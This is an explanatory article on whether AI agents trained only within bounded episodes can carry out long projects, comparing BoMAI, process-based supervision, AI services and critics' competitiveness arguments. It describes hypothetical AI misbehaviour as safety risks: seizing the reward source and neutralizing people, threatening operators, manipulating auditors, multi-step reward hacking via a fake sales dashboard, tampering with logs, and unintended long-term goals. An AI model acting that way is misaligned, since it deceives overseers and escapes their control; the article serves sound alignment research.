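# Can agents that optimize only within bounded episodes do valuable long-term work?

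## What episodic and unambitious agents are

An episodic agent is an AI system whose objective counts only the reward it receives during one bounded stretch of interaction, called an episode. Some AI safety researchers have proposed building very capable systems this way, because an agent with nothing to gain after the episode has little reason to seek money, influence or control over people. But these agents may be less useful for work such as developing a drug or building a company, which takes years and yields most of its payoff late. Some researchers think bounded agents can do such work if people chain many episodes together. Others think that short horizons would make the agents too limited to compete, or that any chain that works has become the kind of far-sighted optimizer its designers wanted to avoid.

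### Reward, value and horizon

The proposals come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical score, called the reward. At each step, the agent takes in an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training changes the policy to increase the reward.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, divide the building of a reward-maximizing agent into three steps: creating a reward signal that expresses satisfaction with the agent, designing an algorithm that learns to maximize that signal, and ensuring that doing the task earns more reward than anything else the agent could do. They argue that the third step fails once the agent is capable enough, because it could seize control of the source of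 its reward, neutralize the people who might interfere, and collect the maximum for the rest of its existence. Power is useful for almost any goal, a point they take from Omohundro's "instrumental convergence" thesis, and a reward maximizer with a long future has much to gain from it.

How much that future counts depends on the objective. Many reinforcement learning systems use discounting, which multiplies a reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A reward of 10 due in twenty steps counts for about 1.2 today if γ = 0.9 and about 8.2 if γ = 0.99. Another tool is the value function, which estimates the total future reward that follows from a state or an action. A chess program rewarded only for winning needs one because almost every move earns nothing by itself and matters for what it leads to.

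Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, write the ordinary objective as a sum of two terms. The agent picks the action that maximizes

immediate reward + expected value of the next state.

Removing the second term, or setting γ to 0, makes the agent greedy, meaning it takes whichever action gives the most immediate reward. The optimization horizon is how many steps ahead the agent considers reward when it picks an action, or how many steps ahead training considers reward when it adjusts the policy. A myopic agent has a very short horizon, in the limit a single step.

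The terms "episodic" and "myopic" are easy to confuse, and the alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote *IID vs Myopia* partly to correct his own confusion of the two. He makes the difference clear by describing an objective in terms of the weight each decision puts on each reward.

| Objective | Weight that the decision at step n puts on the reward at step i |
|---|---|
| One-step myopia | 1 if i = n, otherwise 0 |
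| Episodic | 1 if n and i fall in the same episode, otherwise 0 |
| Exponential discounting | γ to the power (i − n), for every i from n onwards |

An agent can plan extensively within an episode of a thousand steps, but it has no reason to give up reward in this episode for the sake of the next one. Discounting has no such cutoff, because the weights on future rewards shrink but never reach zero. A large enough reward in the distant future can therefore, in principle, still determine what the agent does today.

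### Reward, reasoning and effects

An agent rewarded over a short horizon can still think far ahead and produce work with lasting results. Suppose an engineer asks an agent for a bridge design and scores the answer after ten minutes. The optimization horizon is ten minutes, but the agent may have to reason about decades of traffic, corrosion and floods, because a competent engineer will mark down a design that ignores them. If somebody builds the bridge, it may stand for a century.

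An agent can be unambitious, in the sense of having no incentive to influence the world outside the episode, and still influence it enormously. A short horizon also doesn't rule out every odd way of getting reward within the episode. Demski points out that a system scored on a single prediction can do well by choosing a self-fulfilling prophecy. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail may start the run that makes it come true. This takes no long-term planning, so one-step myopia doesn't prevent it.

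Myopic training, where the training signal covers only near-term consequences, can also be confused with myopic reasoning, where the trained system itself does not consider distant consequences. *Open Problems in Myopia* distinguishes the two and argues that myopic training may produce myopic reasoning but does not guarantee it.

There are at least two reasons why it is not. The first is that good short-term scores can require long-term thought. Imagine a chess agent that receives a perfect rating of its winning chances after each move. Its horizon is one step, but to score well it has to work out what will happen many moves later. A milder version of this already happens in language models. Farquhar and colleagues note that models trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) still write coherent paragraphs.

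The other reason is that training may produce a goal nobody intended. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* gives the example of a model trained to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model might learn that goal, or it might learn to maximize gold coins over all time, which could earn it about as many coins during training. Nothing that happens after the ten minutes affects the training updates, so training does not favor the longer-term goal for its later results, but it does not remove that goal either. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has never selected for consequences a trillion years away but has still produced some people who plan for them.

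The length of an episode also needs careful definition. Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, a natural unit such as one game or one conversation, from the incentivized episode, the stretch of time over which training actively penalizes a model for failing to optimize. The two can differ because developers choose the intuitive episode, while the incentivized episode depends on the training algorithm. For example, a language model's incentivized episode is longer than one token, even if a developer calls each predicted token an episode, because training a transformer (the usual architecture for such models) also favours internal work that helps with later tokens. When a developer says that an agent optimizes only within episodes, what matters for safety is whether this is true of the incentivized episode.

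### Boxed Myopic AI

The clearest example of an unambitious design is Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter introduced in 2019 and developed further in a 2021 journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. BoMAI avoids the gap between training and reasoning because it is an explicit planner, defined mathematically.

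BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Each episode has m timesteps. At every timestep, BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types back some text and a reward between 0 and 1. No information leaves the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining timesteps have a reward of zero. A time limit keeps the operator from staying inside forever. The room would be elaborate to build, but Cohen and colleagues estimate that it would be well within the budget of a nation or a large company.

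At timestep j, BoMAI chooses actions to maximize the expected value of

r(j) + r(j+1) + … + r(m−1),

that is, the reward still to come in the current episode, according to whichever model of the world it finds most probable. Despite its name it is therefore not myopic in the one-step sense. It plans to the end of the episode and stops there.

BoMAI cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room. By then the episode is over and its rewards are final. Power outside the room therefore cannot add to the sum of rewards that BoMAI maximizes.

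The argument is true of BoMAI's actual situation, but BoMAI has to learn that it is. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove unambitiousness only in the limit of many episodes, with high probability, and under an assumption about how much memory certain models of the world require. They offer informal arguments about the early episodes. They also discuss a case in which BoMAI tries to extract reward by threatening the operator with damage outside the room. BoMAI would have no incentive to prevent the damage, since nothing outside the room affects its reward. They reply that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so the operator can prevent the damage by doing nothing.

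### What the capability theorem covers

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter also prove a result about BoMAI's ability, since a sealed box that produced nothing useful would be safe but pointless. The result involves a mentor, a second person besides the operator, who chooses every action in some episodes while BoMAI learns from watching. BoMAI is more likely to hand control to the mentor for an episode when it expects to learn more from it.

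The theorem compares BoMAI's expected reward at the start of each episode with the reward the mentor could expect in its place. For any positive margin, with probability 1, BoMAI's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. A companion theorem limits how often BoMAI calls the mentor. The sum over all episodes of the squared probability of calling the mentor has a finite expected value, so that probability tends to zero, though the bound alone does not imply that the calls ever stop completely. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people could dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with the results, but they would then lose any guarantee of further improvement.

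"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" calls this human-level intelligence and expects BoMAI to do far better than the mentor in practice. It speculates that, with enough relevant data on cancer, BoMAI could propose groundbreaking research even if the mentor had no gift for the subject. That may be so, but the theorem guarantees much less.

The standard for the agent's performance is the reward per episode of a human mentor, who works in the same room for the same amount of time. If no human could finish a project at that screen in m timesteps, an agent that only matches the mentor will not finish it either. All the reward arrives before the door opens, so it cannot depend on what happens afterwards. For example, the agent is rewarded for a proposed cancer treatment according to how promising it looks to the operator, years before a clinical trial could show whether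 it works.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a resulting weakness. BoMAI "has an incentive to provide a convincing solution", and the set-up favours correct solutions only as far as the operator can recognize them. They consider this kind of failure tolerable because people can discover a bad answer, learn from it and try again in later episodes. The 2021 paper adds two variants that aim at correctness more directly. One puts two agents in the box to argue opposite sides of a question. The other drops the operator's reward and has the agent choose text that improves the operator's predictions of real events. Cohen and colleagues warn that, outside the box, the second variant would have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better predictor.

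The last limit is that nobody can run BoMAI. The proofs require its hypotheses to include the true description of the world, so it would have to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives. "Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" calls BoMAI "wildly intractable" and offers it as a guide for possible future designs that are workable. The theorem also gives no limit on how long BoMAI takes to catch up with the mentor. BoMAI does show that an agent can earn high reward within episodes and be indifferent to outside power. It does not show whether reward within episodes adds up to long projects, and the obvious thing to try is chaining the episodes.

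### Competitiveness and the alignment tax

A design that is safe but much weaker than its rivals may never be used. Researchers therefore ask whether a safer design is competitive, meaning about as capable and as cheap as the best alternative. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, distinguishes two kinds of competitiveness. A design has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over others could use the training procedure without losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs that people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger requires both because the proposal to "do nothing" is also quite safe, but it doesn't protect the world from AI that others build. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the same two parts but calls the first implementation competitiveness, while AI Impacts' *Three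 kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes performance, cost and date.

The alignment tax is the capability, money or time that a developer gives up by using the safer design. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposes measuring the lost capability by how much extra computation the safer model needs to match the unaligned one. If it has to produce two answers every time and keep the better one, it uses twice the computation, so the tax is 100 percent. The reference entry *alignment tax* describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version, to the maximum tax, where the aligned system has lost all its performance.

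Bounded agents can do well on one half of Hubinger's split and poorly on the other. Training on short episodes may well be cheap, since scores come back quickly and developers can run an enormous number of episodes. The trained agent may still be poor at a job whose benefits take a year to appear. Developers might try to fix this by having an overseer reward steps that look useful for the long run, but skilled judgment costs money, so part of the tax then moves from the finished system to its training.

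Where the tax falls, and how large it is, depends mostly on who or what supplies the foresight that the agent's own objective does not. An agent with a long horizon can get its foresight from a value function that training has fitted to results, including results that came in long after the action. An agent whose objective stops at the end of the episode lacks that source, but someone or something still has to judge, in the first month of a project, which step will turn out to have been right in the twelfth.

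## The case that bounded agents can carry out long projects

Supporters of bounded agents argue that people can get long-term foresight from an agent without giving it a long-term goal. They can ask for a plan, or for the next step of one, and reward the agent immediately for how good the answer looks. The agent then considers what will happen months later because doing so earns reward now. People turn its answers into a long project by asking the questions, checking the answers and bringing back the results.

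### Chaining episodes

Cohen and colleagues describe such an arrangement for BoMAI, a boxed agent that maximizes reward only until its operator leaves the room. Suppose BoMAI gives a convincing solution to a problem, and people later discover that it is faulty. They now understand the problem better. A team of operators goes in to evaluate a new proposal, and in the next episode asks for the best argument that this proposal will fail. If BoMAI convinces them, they go back for another proposal and are better able to judge it.

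The short horizon helps here, because an agent that cared about later episodes might defend its old proposal to protect its reputation, or plant a flaw that it could expose the next day for an easy reward. BoMAI gains nothing from either, since it maximizes only the current episode's reward. It still carries knowledge forward, because it learns its world model from all past episodes.

The protocol borrows from proposals for debate between AI systems, which rest on the hope that false but convincing arguments are rarer when a capable opponent is looking for flaws. No theorem shows that the chain converges on correct answers.

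A second arrangement lets the agent act in the world between bouts of thinking. Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, imagines an AI company that expects to build transformative AI within a year and wants to reduce the danger from less careful rivals. The company could train "process-based" systems, which are rewarded for plans that people approve of and rarely or never for outcomes. Karnofsky suggests that these limited systems might be capable enough to help with the company's main goals, such as finding better ways to align AI, though he does not think this especially likely.

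Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, sets out the procedure in detail after a long exchange with Karnofsky. It is a loop:

1. The AI thinks about what to do next, up to some time limit. The next thing may be more thinking.
2. Somebody or something carries out the step.
3. The loop starts again.

While the AI thinks, it cannot send data to the internet or talk to people, though it may consult a saved copy of the web. It then proposes a step, either a suggestion for people to follow or an action that a simple script can perform, such as sending a particular email. In a small fraction of cases, auditors pause the process before the step is carried out and judge how reasonable the proposal looks, perhaps by comparing it with other proposals the AI makes from the same starting point.

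Training signals come only from those audits, and each signal adjusts only the thinking the AI has done since the previous step. The training algorithm treats everything earlier as fixed. In a recurrent network, for example, developers would propagate the signal back only to the end of the previous step.

Byrnes uses the example of a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distance. Suppose the AI thinks for five hours and then proposes an email to a supplier. The auditors rate the email without sending it. If they waited to see whether the project succeeded, they might reward an email that won the supplier over with a lie nobody noticed. Training would then make such lies more likely, and over many rounds the AI could become better at manipulating people and gaining influence, which the loop is meant to prevent.

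The AI can still use the supplier's answer as information in its next round of thinking, but the answer is never used to score the email. The AI can therefore respond to events over a months-long project, even though training never rewards it for how those events turned out. Because audits are occasional, it can work on its own most of the time. Byrnes agrees that the loop would stop the spiral, but expects an AI trained this way to be far too weak to compete.

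The auditors have to understand the proposal, but not the five hours of thinking behind it. Karnofsky gives the example of a request for a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as the best available. One system might return obscure software and detailed instructions for factory workers, with the assurance that its instructions have worked before. Another might explain the engineering so well that a human team could work out the rest. Auditors could judge the second answer before anyone built a panel, but could judge the first only by having the panel built and tested.

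### Services that plan without pursuing the plan

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that advanced AI needs to be a single agent. He describes AI services, systems that deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. Translation is his standard example. A superb translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but its task ends when it delivers the text. Any computation it spends on something else makes it slower or worse, so Drexler expects strong optimization to keep a service on its task. He uses the term "comprehensive AI services" for a collection of services broad enough to do whatever people want from general AI, including developing new services on request.

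Drexler argues that components with limited jobs can together produce long-term plans, which seem like the hard case because a good plan is about the distant future. In engineering design, one component talks with the client about what to build, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. The central component is a search process that generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the client's objectives and constraints. A shared library stores earlier designs for reuse. None of these components has the job of bringing about a particular state of the world, and the search ends once the client has the design.

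An adviser could still cause trouble by manipulating the client into following its plan. Drexler argues that this depends on what the developers optimize. If a plan is worth nothing when the client ignores it, an adviser optimized for results maximizes

probability that the client follows the plan × value of the plan if followed.

He proposes to drop the first factor, the client's chance of accepting the plan, and optimize only the plan's value if followed. Suppose plan A would save a company $100 million but has a 30 percent chance of being accepted, while plan B would save $60 million and has a 90 percent chance. An adviser that optimizes for results expects $30 million from A and $54 million from B, so it recommends B. It could do even better by exaggerating A's benefits until the client is 90 percent likely to accept, which would be worth $90 million. An adviser that optimizes only the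 plan's value if followed recommends A and gains nothing by exaggerating, because the client's chance of accepting is not in its objective.

This removes one motive for manipulation, but competition among developers for users may restore it. Drexler concedes that the most popular advisers may then be those that give the most seductive advice.

The same approach applies to work that takes decades. Other researchers had warned that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give the whole task to one system. Biomedical research consists of many jobs, such as developing laboratory techniques, modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and allocating money, with regulators, physicians and patients also making decisions. AI services could do or assist with each job. The institutions that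 commission the work would hold the long-term aim, as they do now.

People could also keep making the strategic decisions. Drexler accepts that competition will push militaries and traders to hand fast tactical choices to machines. People have more time for strategic decisions, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer them excellent options to choose from. A strategy chosen slowly can still allow a fast response. For example, US planners revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for retaliation at very short notice.

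Drexler extends the argument to AI research, which many people expected a self-improving agent to take over. In his account, some services look for better algorithms and training methods, others use these to build and test new systems, and the new systems perform tasks outside AI research. Better tools speed up the next round of research, so the technology improves itself without any single system rewriting its own code. People can set the aims of the research, assess its results and watch for danger without taking part in every cycle, so their oversight need not slow it down. Building applications requires much more human guidance because they affect people directly.

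Agents are therefore an optional product. A developer could use AI services to build one, and Drexler expects demand for some systems that plan and act in the world. But he thinks an open-ended, self-improving agent would add little to a collection of services that can already produce new services. He argues from how engineers divide up work and from the claim that efficiency keeps components on task, but he does not demonstrate his case with a working system. He also expects that the human organizations using these services may still pursue power eagerly.

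### A billion dollars, one suggestion at a time

Carlsmith makes a similar argument about a single AI and one ambitious goal. In the example, a user wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but does not know how. The AI can find a plan and adapt it as events unfold, but it cares only about the reward the user gives for its latest suggestion.

The argument assumes that answers are easier to check than to generate. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 8,633 is 89 times 97, but finding the factors takes more work. Similarly, a user who could never have thought of a brilliant business move may recognize one when the AI explains it. If the user rewards only suggestions that lead towards making a billion dollars legally and ethically, the AI can best earn reward today by finding such suggestions, which requires thinking hard about what will happen next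 year.

Carlsmith sets two main conditions. The user must be able to recognize good next steps, including whether they are legal and ethical, and the AI must not be powerful enough to seize control of the reward process. The first condition is harder to meet than the arithmetic example suggests. A user can check two factors immediately by multiplying them, but has to judge a business move before knowing how customers and competitors will react, which determines its value.

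Some researchers object that if people use AI to achieve a long-term outcome they could not have achieved themselves, they must have used a superhuman mind working towards a long-term goal, with the usual dangers. Carlsmith agrees that the AI applies some optimization to a long-term goal, but only the kind that the user's short-term judgments reward. He suggests thinking of the AI as a succession of separate agents, each with a very short horizon. If the user judges badly, the likely result is a plan that looks good but fails, rather than one designed to help the AI take over. Critics reply that a plan powerful enough to earn a billion dollars may be dangerous whatever the AI wanted.

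Carlsmith is mainly interested in AI safety research, and the billion dollars is only a toy example. He thinks short-horizon systems could do much of this research, including writing papers for people and other AIs to assess, running short experiments, finding bugs in code and testing security.

He also lists four reasons why someone could accept all this and remain pessimistic:

- The tasks that matter most may be too hard for people even to check.
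- Developers may lack enough control over an AI's goals to make it care only about the short term.
- Someone may be able to turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one fairly easily.
- Training long-horizon systems directly may simply work better.

Carlsmith calls all four concerns fair and thinks people may well train AIs with long-term goals anyway. He claims that a short-horizon system can, in some cases, do superhuman long-term work, and that this is considerably safer than giving an AI the long-term goal directly.

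### Planning in a chaotic world

The last of those worries would matter less if far-sighted planners had little advantage. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) argue that they do have little. They distinguish work that people can evaluate on its own merits, such as a program, a bridge design or a scientific paper, from strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until they have played out. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage in the first kind of work.

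Their reason is that chaos makes prediction break down at some finite horizon in many real systems. Events further ahead take more skill and data to predict, but they are also inherently more uncertain. Beyond the horizon, even a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone using simple rules of thumb, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

Barak and Edelman therefore compare far-sighted AI with people who have short-term AI to help them. They imagine two firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, a reason the board can examine. An AI chief executive might pursue a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen because of millions of possible continuations. The board would have to follow that strategy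 blindly for years to get any benefit. Barak and Edelman think such strategies lose much of their value outside chess because the real world is so unpredictable.

Barak and Edelman take cognitive scores from Swedish army entrance tests as a sign that long-range leadership depends less on raw cognitive ability than technical work does. Doctors averaged 7.4 and economists 7, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 and mayors 6.2. Yet those executives earned about three times as much as the doctors.

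This evidence is weak. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the executives are still well above average, that a test captures only some of the relevant abilities, and that experience matters a lot. High pay could even be a sign that an able executive makes a large difference to a company.

In the main reply to the essay, the same commenter agreed that short, well-defined decisions probably suit AI best, but argued that developers could end up with far-sighted AI even if they never wanted its long-range planning. A company training an AI to write code could judge the code by reading it, or could run it and see what users say in the first hour. Running it is usually more informative, especially when the AI is a better programmer than its judges. But training on those results also rewards code that hides errors or tampers with the logs.

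If the company discovers the tampering weeks later, it may add those cases to the training data as examples to avoid. The AI might then learn not to tamper, or it might learn to avoid only the tampering that people will eventually catch, which means caring about what happens weeks later. The commenter guessed there was roughly a 40 percent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using 2022 methods. Another participant replied that companies would have strong reasons of their own to prevent it, just as they try to prevent shoddy accounting.

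The reply disputes the assumption that developers who need only short-term work will train only short-term systems. It argues that feedback from results is so useful that they may train long-term systems too. It leaves the argument about chaos largely intact.

### When results come too late

Some long projects, though, produce few results to train on. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) starts from this problem. Ought was then building Elicit, an AI research assistant. Stuhlmüller and Byun place AI systems on a spectrum. At one end, developers train the whole system on its final results. At the other, they break the task into steps that people understand and supervise each step directly.

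Training on results works best when results are quick and plentiful. An AI can learn from millions of examples what keeps people watching videos or persuades them in a short conversation, but nobody has millions of examples of how policies turned out after thirty years. Stuhlmüller and Byun therefore argue that supervising the process an AI uses, rather than its results, can make it more capable, as well as safer, at long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research. Without such supervision, AI may become very good at persuasion but remain poor at working out a vaccine's long-term consequences.

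People already trust a lot of work because of the process that produced it. Archaeologists estimate the age of the oldest stone tools from the surrounding sediment, whose iron-bearing minerals record the state of the Earth's magnetic field when the layer formed. They cannot look up the true age to check the estimate. Ought proposes a similar approach for a system that helps a person decide whether to take iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks whether each one is relevant and well designed, discards those that aren't, and summarizes the rest. A reviewer can check each step without waiting to see how the person's health turns out.

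The main technical problem is dividing a long task into short subtasks that make sense on their own. Developers could do this by hand, or the system could do it as it works, since dividing a task is itself a task that people can supervise. Drexler's services fall in the middle of the spectrum, because each has a clearly defined role but developers may train it on its own results. Ought's version is also stricter than Karnofsky's loop, because it tries to limit the hidden computation within each step, while the loop allows hours of it as long as the AI stays in its box.

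Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that, for any single measure of success, developers could almost always do better by training the whole system on that measure. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced earlier, carefully structured ones. Their case is therefore strongest where a good measure is available too late or not at all, as with a thirty-year climate policy but not a month-long software project with reliable tests.

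### What the view has to assume

None of these works tests a chain of bounded agents on a project that lasts for months. They give reasons to expect that such a chain could succeed, but those reasons depend on assumptions about the work and the people supervising it.

The work has to divide into pieces that an agent can finish within an episode and that still fit together afterwards. That is plausible for a literature review or a bridge design, but less obviously so for a scientific theory, where the most important step may be noticing that everyone has divided the problem wrongly.

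The overseer also has to recognize a good next step before its results are known. The overseer doesn't need to invent the step, and can use other AI systems to look for faults in it. But if the best move in the first month looks like a mistake until the tenth month, an agent rewarded for approval has no reason to propose it.

Finally, each episode must pass nothing harmful on to the next. A long project can't start over every episode, so its files, code, designs and decisions must persist, and so must the operators' beliefs. Cohen and colleagues rely on those beliefs persisting when they expect each round of criticism to make the operators better judges. But if BoMAI convinces the operators of something false, they will also use that belief to judge the next episode's proposal.

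## The case that short horizons give up too much

Critics of bounded agents doubt that an overseer can reliably recognize a good step before its results arrive. People are much better at recognizing success than at predicting it, and ordinary reinforcement learning only requires them to recognize it. If an agent's reward stops at the end of a short episode, somebody has to predict whether its steps will lead to success later.

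### Judging an email before the reply

In 2020, AI safety researchers debated this using the example of an agent that sends an email. The overseer of a myopic agent has to decide immediately whether the email was good. The overseer of a far-sighted agent can give zero reward at first, then a high or low reward once a reply makes it clearer how good the email was. The training algorithm then works out how much of that reward to attribute to earlier steps, which is called credit assignment.

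A one-step myopic agent has a discount factor (γ) of 0, so a later reward for getting a reply adds nothing to the estimated value of sending an email, and training doesn't teach the agent to send emails to get replies.

The critics added that it is easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction than from a draft, and a startup idea after somebody has built the company. They also pointed to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. Its developers could use a very simple reward because a computer can easily tell who has won a game of Go. If they had needed to score each move as the program made it, they would have had to understand superhuman moves before they had a program that could find them. The critics thought this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

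Developers can reward an agent for results without waiting months for every reward. The critics expected most training to happen in simulations, where an agent can try out a sequence of actions cheaply. Developers could then let the agent work in the real world for a week or a month and reward it for the results. Many results would show up within minutes, such as having to go back after a wrong turn.

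Supporters of myopic training replied that somebody has to predict long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to see what an action does before rewarding it. Either the agent predicts the effects and acts on its own view of which ones are good, or the overseer predicts them, perhaps with the agent's help. The supporters preferred the overseer because they did not trust the agent to choose what people would consider good.

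The critics accepted that feedback on plans lasting years or decades must rely on prediction. Their objection therefore applies mainly to results that arrive too late to count toward a myopic agent's reward but early enough for developers to train on, such as a reply next week or sales next quarter. A project that lasts for months produces many such results.

The supporters also argued that approval makes learning easier. An agent that gets one reward after a thousand steps has to discover which steps mattered, and that can take an enormous number of attempts. With approval reward, the overseer has already judged each step, and the agent only has to learn a fixed score for it. The critics agreed that myopic training would look more competitive if long-range credit assignment proved to be a major bottleneck.

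The size of the loss also depends on how good the alternative reward would have been. The supporters conceded that approval would be a significant handicap if people could specify outcome rewards correctly, but they doubted that people could. In a well-known experiment with a boat-racing game, an agent learned to go in circles collecting points, although its developers wanted it to finish the race. A person watching would not have approved. Some of the high scores that developers get from outcome rewards similarly reflect behavior that nobody wanted.

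### Waiting for the reply

An obvious compromise, which the critics called semi-myopia, is to let the agent work for a while and then score each step separately in light of everything that happened. For example, the overseer might read the reply to an email before giving the email 8 out of 10. The training algorithm is still myopic, since each score affects only its own step, but the overseer can now take actual consequences into account. This would be easy to set up, because most deep reinforcement learning algorithms already wait until a run ends before using its rewards.

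If the overseer waits to see results before scoring each step, training can reward manipulation again. Suppose an agent that manages sales spends nine steps building a dashboard that counts cancelled orders as sales, then reports a record month in the tenth. An overseer who scored each step as it happened would give the first nine ordinary scores, because they look like routine programming. An overseer who waits for the report, and believes it, gives all nine high scores. Training then reinforces the whole plan, much as it would if the agent had received one large reward for the record month, because the overseer has assigned credit to the earlier steps as the algorithm would have done.

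In multi-step reward hacking, an agent earns high reward through an unwanted strategy that depends on combining two or more steps. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA to prevent this, and they report that it can do so even when people cannot detect the hack.

In a milder compromise, the overseer sees only the immediate result of each step before rating it. For example, an agent booking a table on a restaurant's website might click on the menu by mistake. The overseer sees the wrong page open and gives the click a lower rating. Even an overseer who misses the mistake can approve of going back at the next step, so the agent may be slow but will probably get the table. An agent following an unwanted plan could raise its ratings only if the plan produced results almost immediately. Overseers who wait longer know more about whether a step worked, but the agent has also had more time to influence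 what they believe.

### What the auditors don't know

Byrnes makes a more detailed case in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, which criticizes the loop of boxed thinking and occasional audits. He imagines one company that makes its team use this loop and another that lets its team do whatever produces the most powerful AI. He expects the second to be far ahead by the time AI is close to transforming the world. He thought the alignment tax might be zero or even negative for the AI systems of 2023, which were not very good at figuring things out.

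Byrnes suggests imagining this AI as a worker who believes, while writing each email, that the world will end just before it is sent and that the boss will then judge the draft at the gates of heaven. When the world doesn't end, the worker believes the same thing about the next email. This worker cares about an email's effects only as far as the boss would foresee them. Byrnes warns against thinking of the AI as an employee who doesn't care about the project, because even a lazy employee has to face the boss next week and get through a performance review in two months.

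One result is that the AI would make poor use of what it had learned during the project. Suppose it is designing an airplane and proposes to ask the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. That may be an excellent question, but the auditors can't tell unless they know a great deal about this particular design, aerospace engineering, and metallurgy.

Byrnes argues that the auditors must be able to pick this proposal out of 1,000 or 1,000,000 similar ones as the only one that moves the project forward, not just see that the question is reasonable. The AI looks for whatever will score best. If a thousand proposals would score equally well, it has no reason to choose the useful one, since only the auditors care whether the airplane gets built. The auditors could meet this standard by redoing much of the project themselves, but then an audit might take nearly as much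 effort as the work itself.

The standard may be too strict. In most projects, more than one proposal in a thousand would help. The AI can also explain its proposal, and a good explanation may show the auditors why this question matters more than the others. But the AI would learn to write equally convincing explanations for useless proposals wherever the auditors couldn't check them.

Byrnes also thinks the AI would be bad at finding out what it needs to know. In his example, an AI working on lidar writes that it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes buying the American safety standard for $225. But it may already know the rule from other reading, and may be proposing the purchase because it has learned that auditors like proposals that sound careful.

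The auditors can ask whether they would be unsure in the AI's place, but they have read different things and had different ideas than the AI has. They would end up rewarding purchases that look likely to clear up confusion, whether or not the AI was confused. If they could read the AI's internal states well enough to see what it knew, they could reward honest reports of uncertainty, but Byrnes assumes they can't.

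His last example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled expert commentators and turned out to be very strong. Byrnes quotes Go experts who said of AlphaGo's style that if they played such moves, "our teachers would slap our wrists". A program that had learned from those teachers' approval would not have made such moves. Byrnes accepts that long, careful audits with AI help would reduce this problem, but doubts they would remove it.

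He concludes that the tax could be infinite, meaning that an AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. But he assumes that advanced AI will learn roughly as he thinks a human brain does, by reinforcement learning with a model of the world and a value function. He warns that his conclusion may not hold for language models.

The bolt example suggests why it might not. A language model has learned from human writing what engineers tend to ask their suppliers, so it is likely to propose sensible questions before anyone has audited it. The audits then have to improve that tendency, whereas in a brain-like system they would have to create much more of it. Byrnes offers no experiments on any of the three costs, and worries that he may have missed good counterarguments by not looking hard enough.

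### Tools and agents

In an older argument, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern compares tool AIs, which only provide information, with agent AIs, which take actions. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it works out and displays routes, but a person decides where to drive. Gwern argues that agents will beat tools both at getting things done and at learning.

A tool has to wait for a person to act on its answers. If a human overseer takes up half of a trading system's decision time, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. People may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where human players use chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves and later chose among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

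A less obvious argument is that a system can learn more when it chooses its own data. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat learns little from another dog, and a system that can choose its data can get more cats instead. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never grip anything, so a program trained only on recordings of those movements has almost no successes to learn from. A program that controls the arm can try something, detect that it got a little closer, and try again. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself, which produced positions that were not in its data from human games.

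Gwern also gives what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. This assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a horizon long enough to benefit from exploration. A one-step agent fails the second condition, because it gains nothing from an experiment whose benefits come only at the next step.

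But an agent with bounded episodes can meet that condition, and most of Gwern's examples fit inside short episodes. A game of Go lasts a few hundred moves, and a robot's grip takes seconds. These examples are good evidence that AI learns more when it can act and see the results, but much weaker evidence that it needs rewards from months later. The argument is therefore stronger against designs that only give advice than against bounded agents in general. Even in Byrnes's loop, the AI rarely has to wait for a person.

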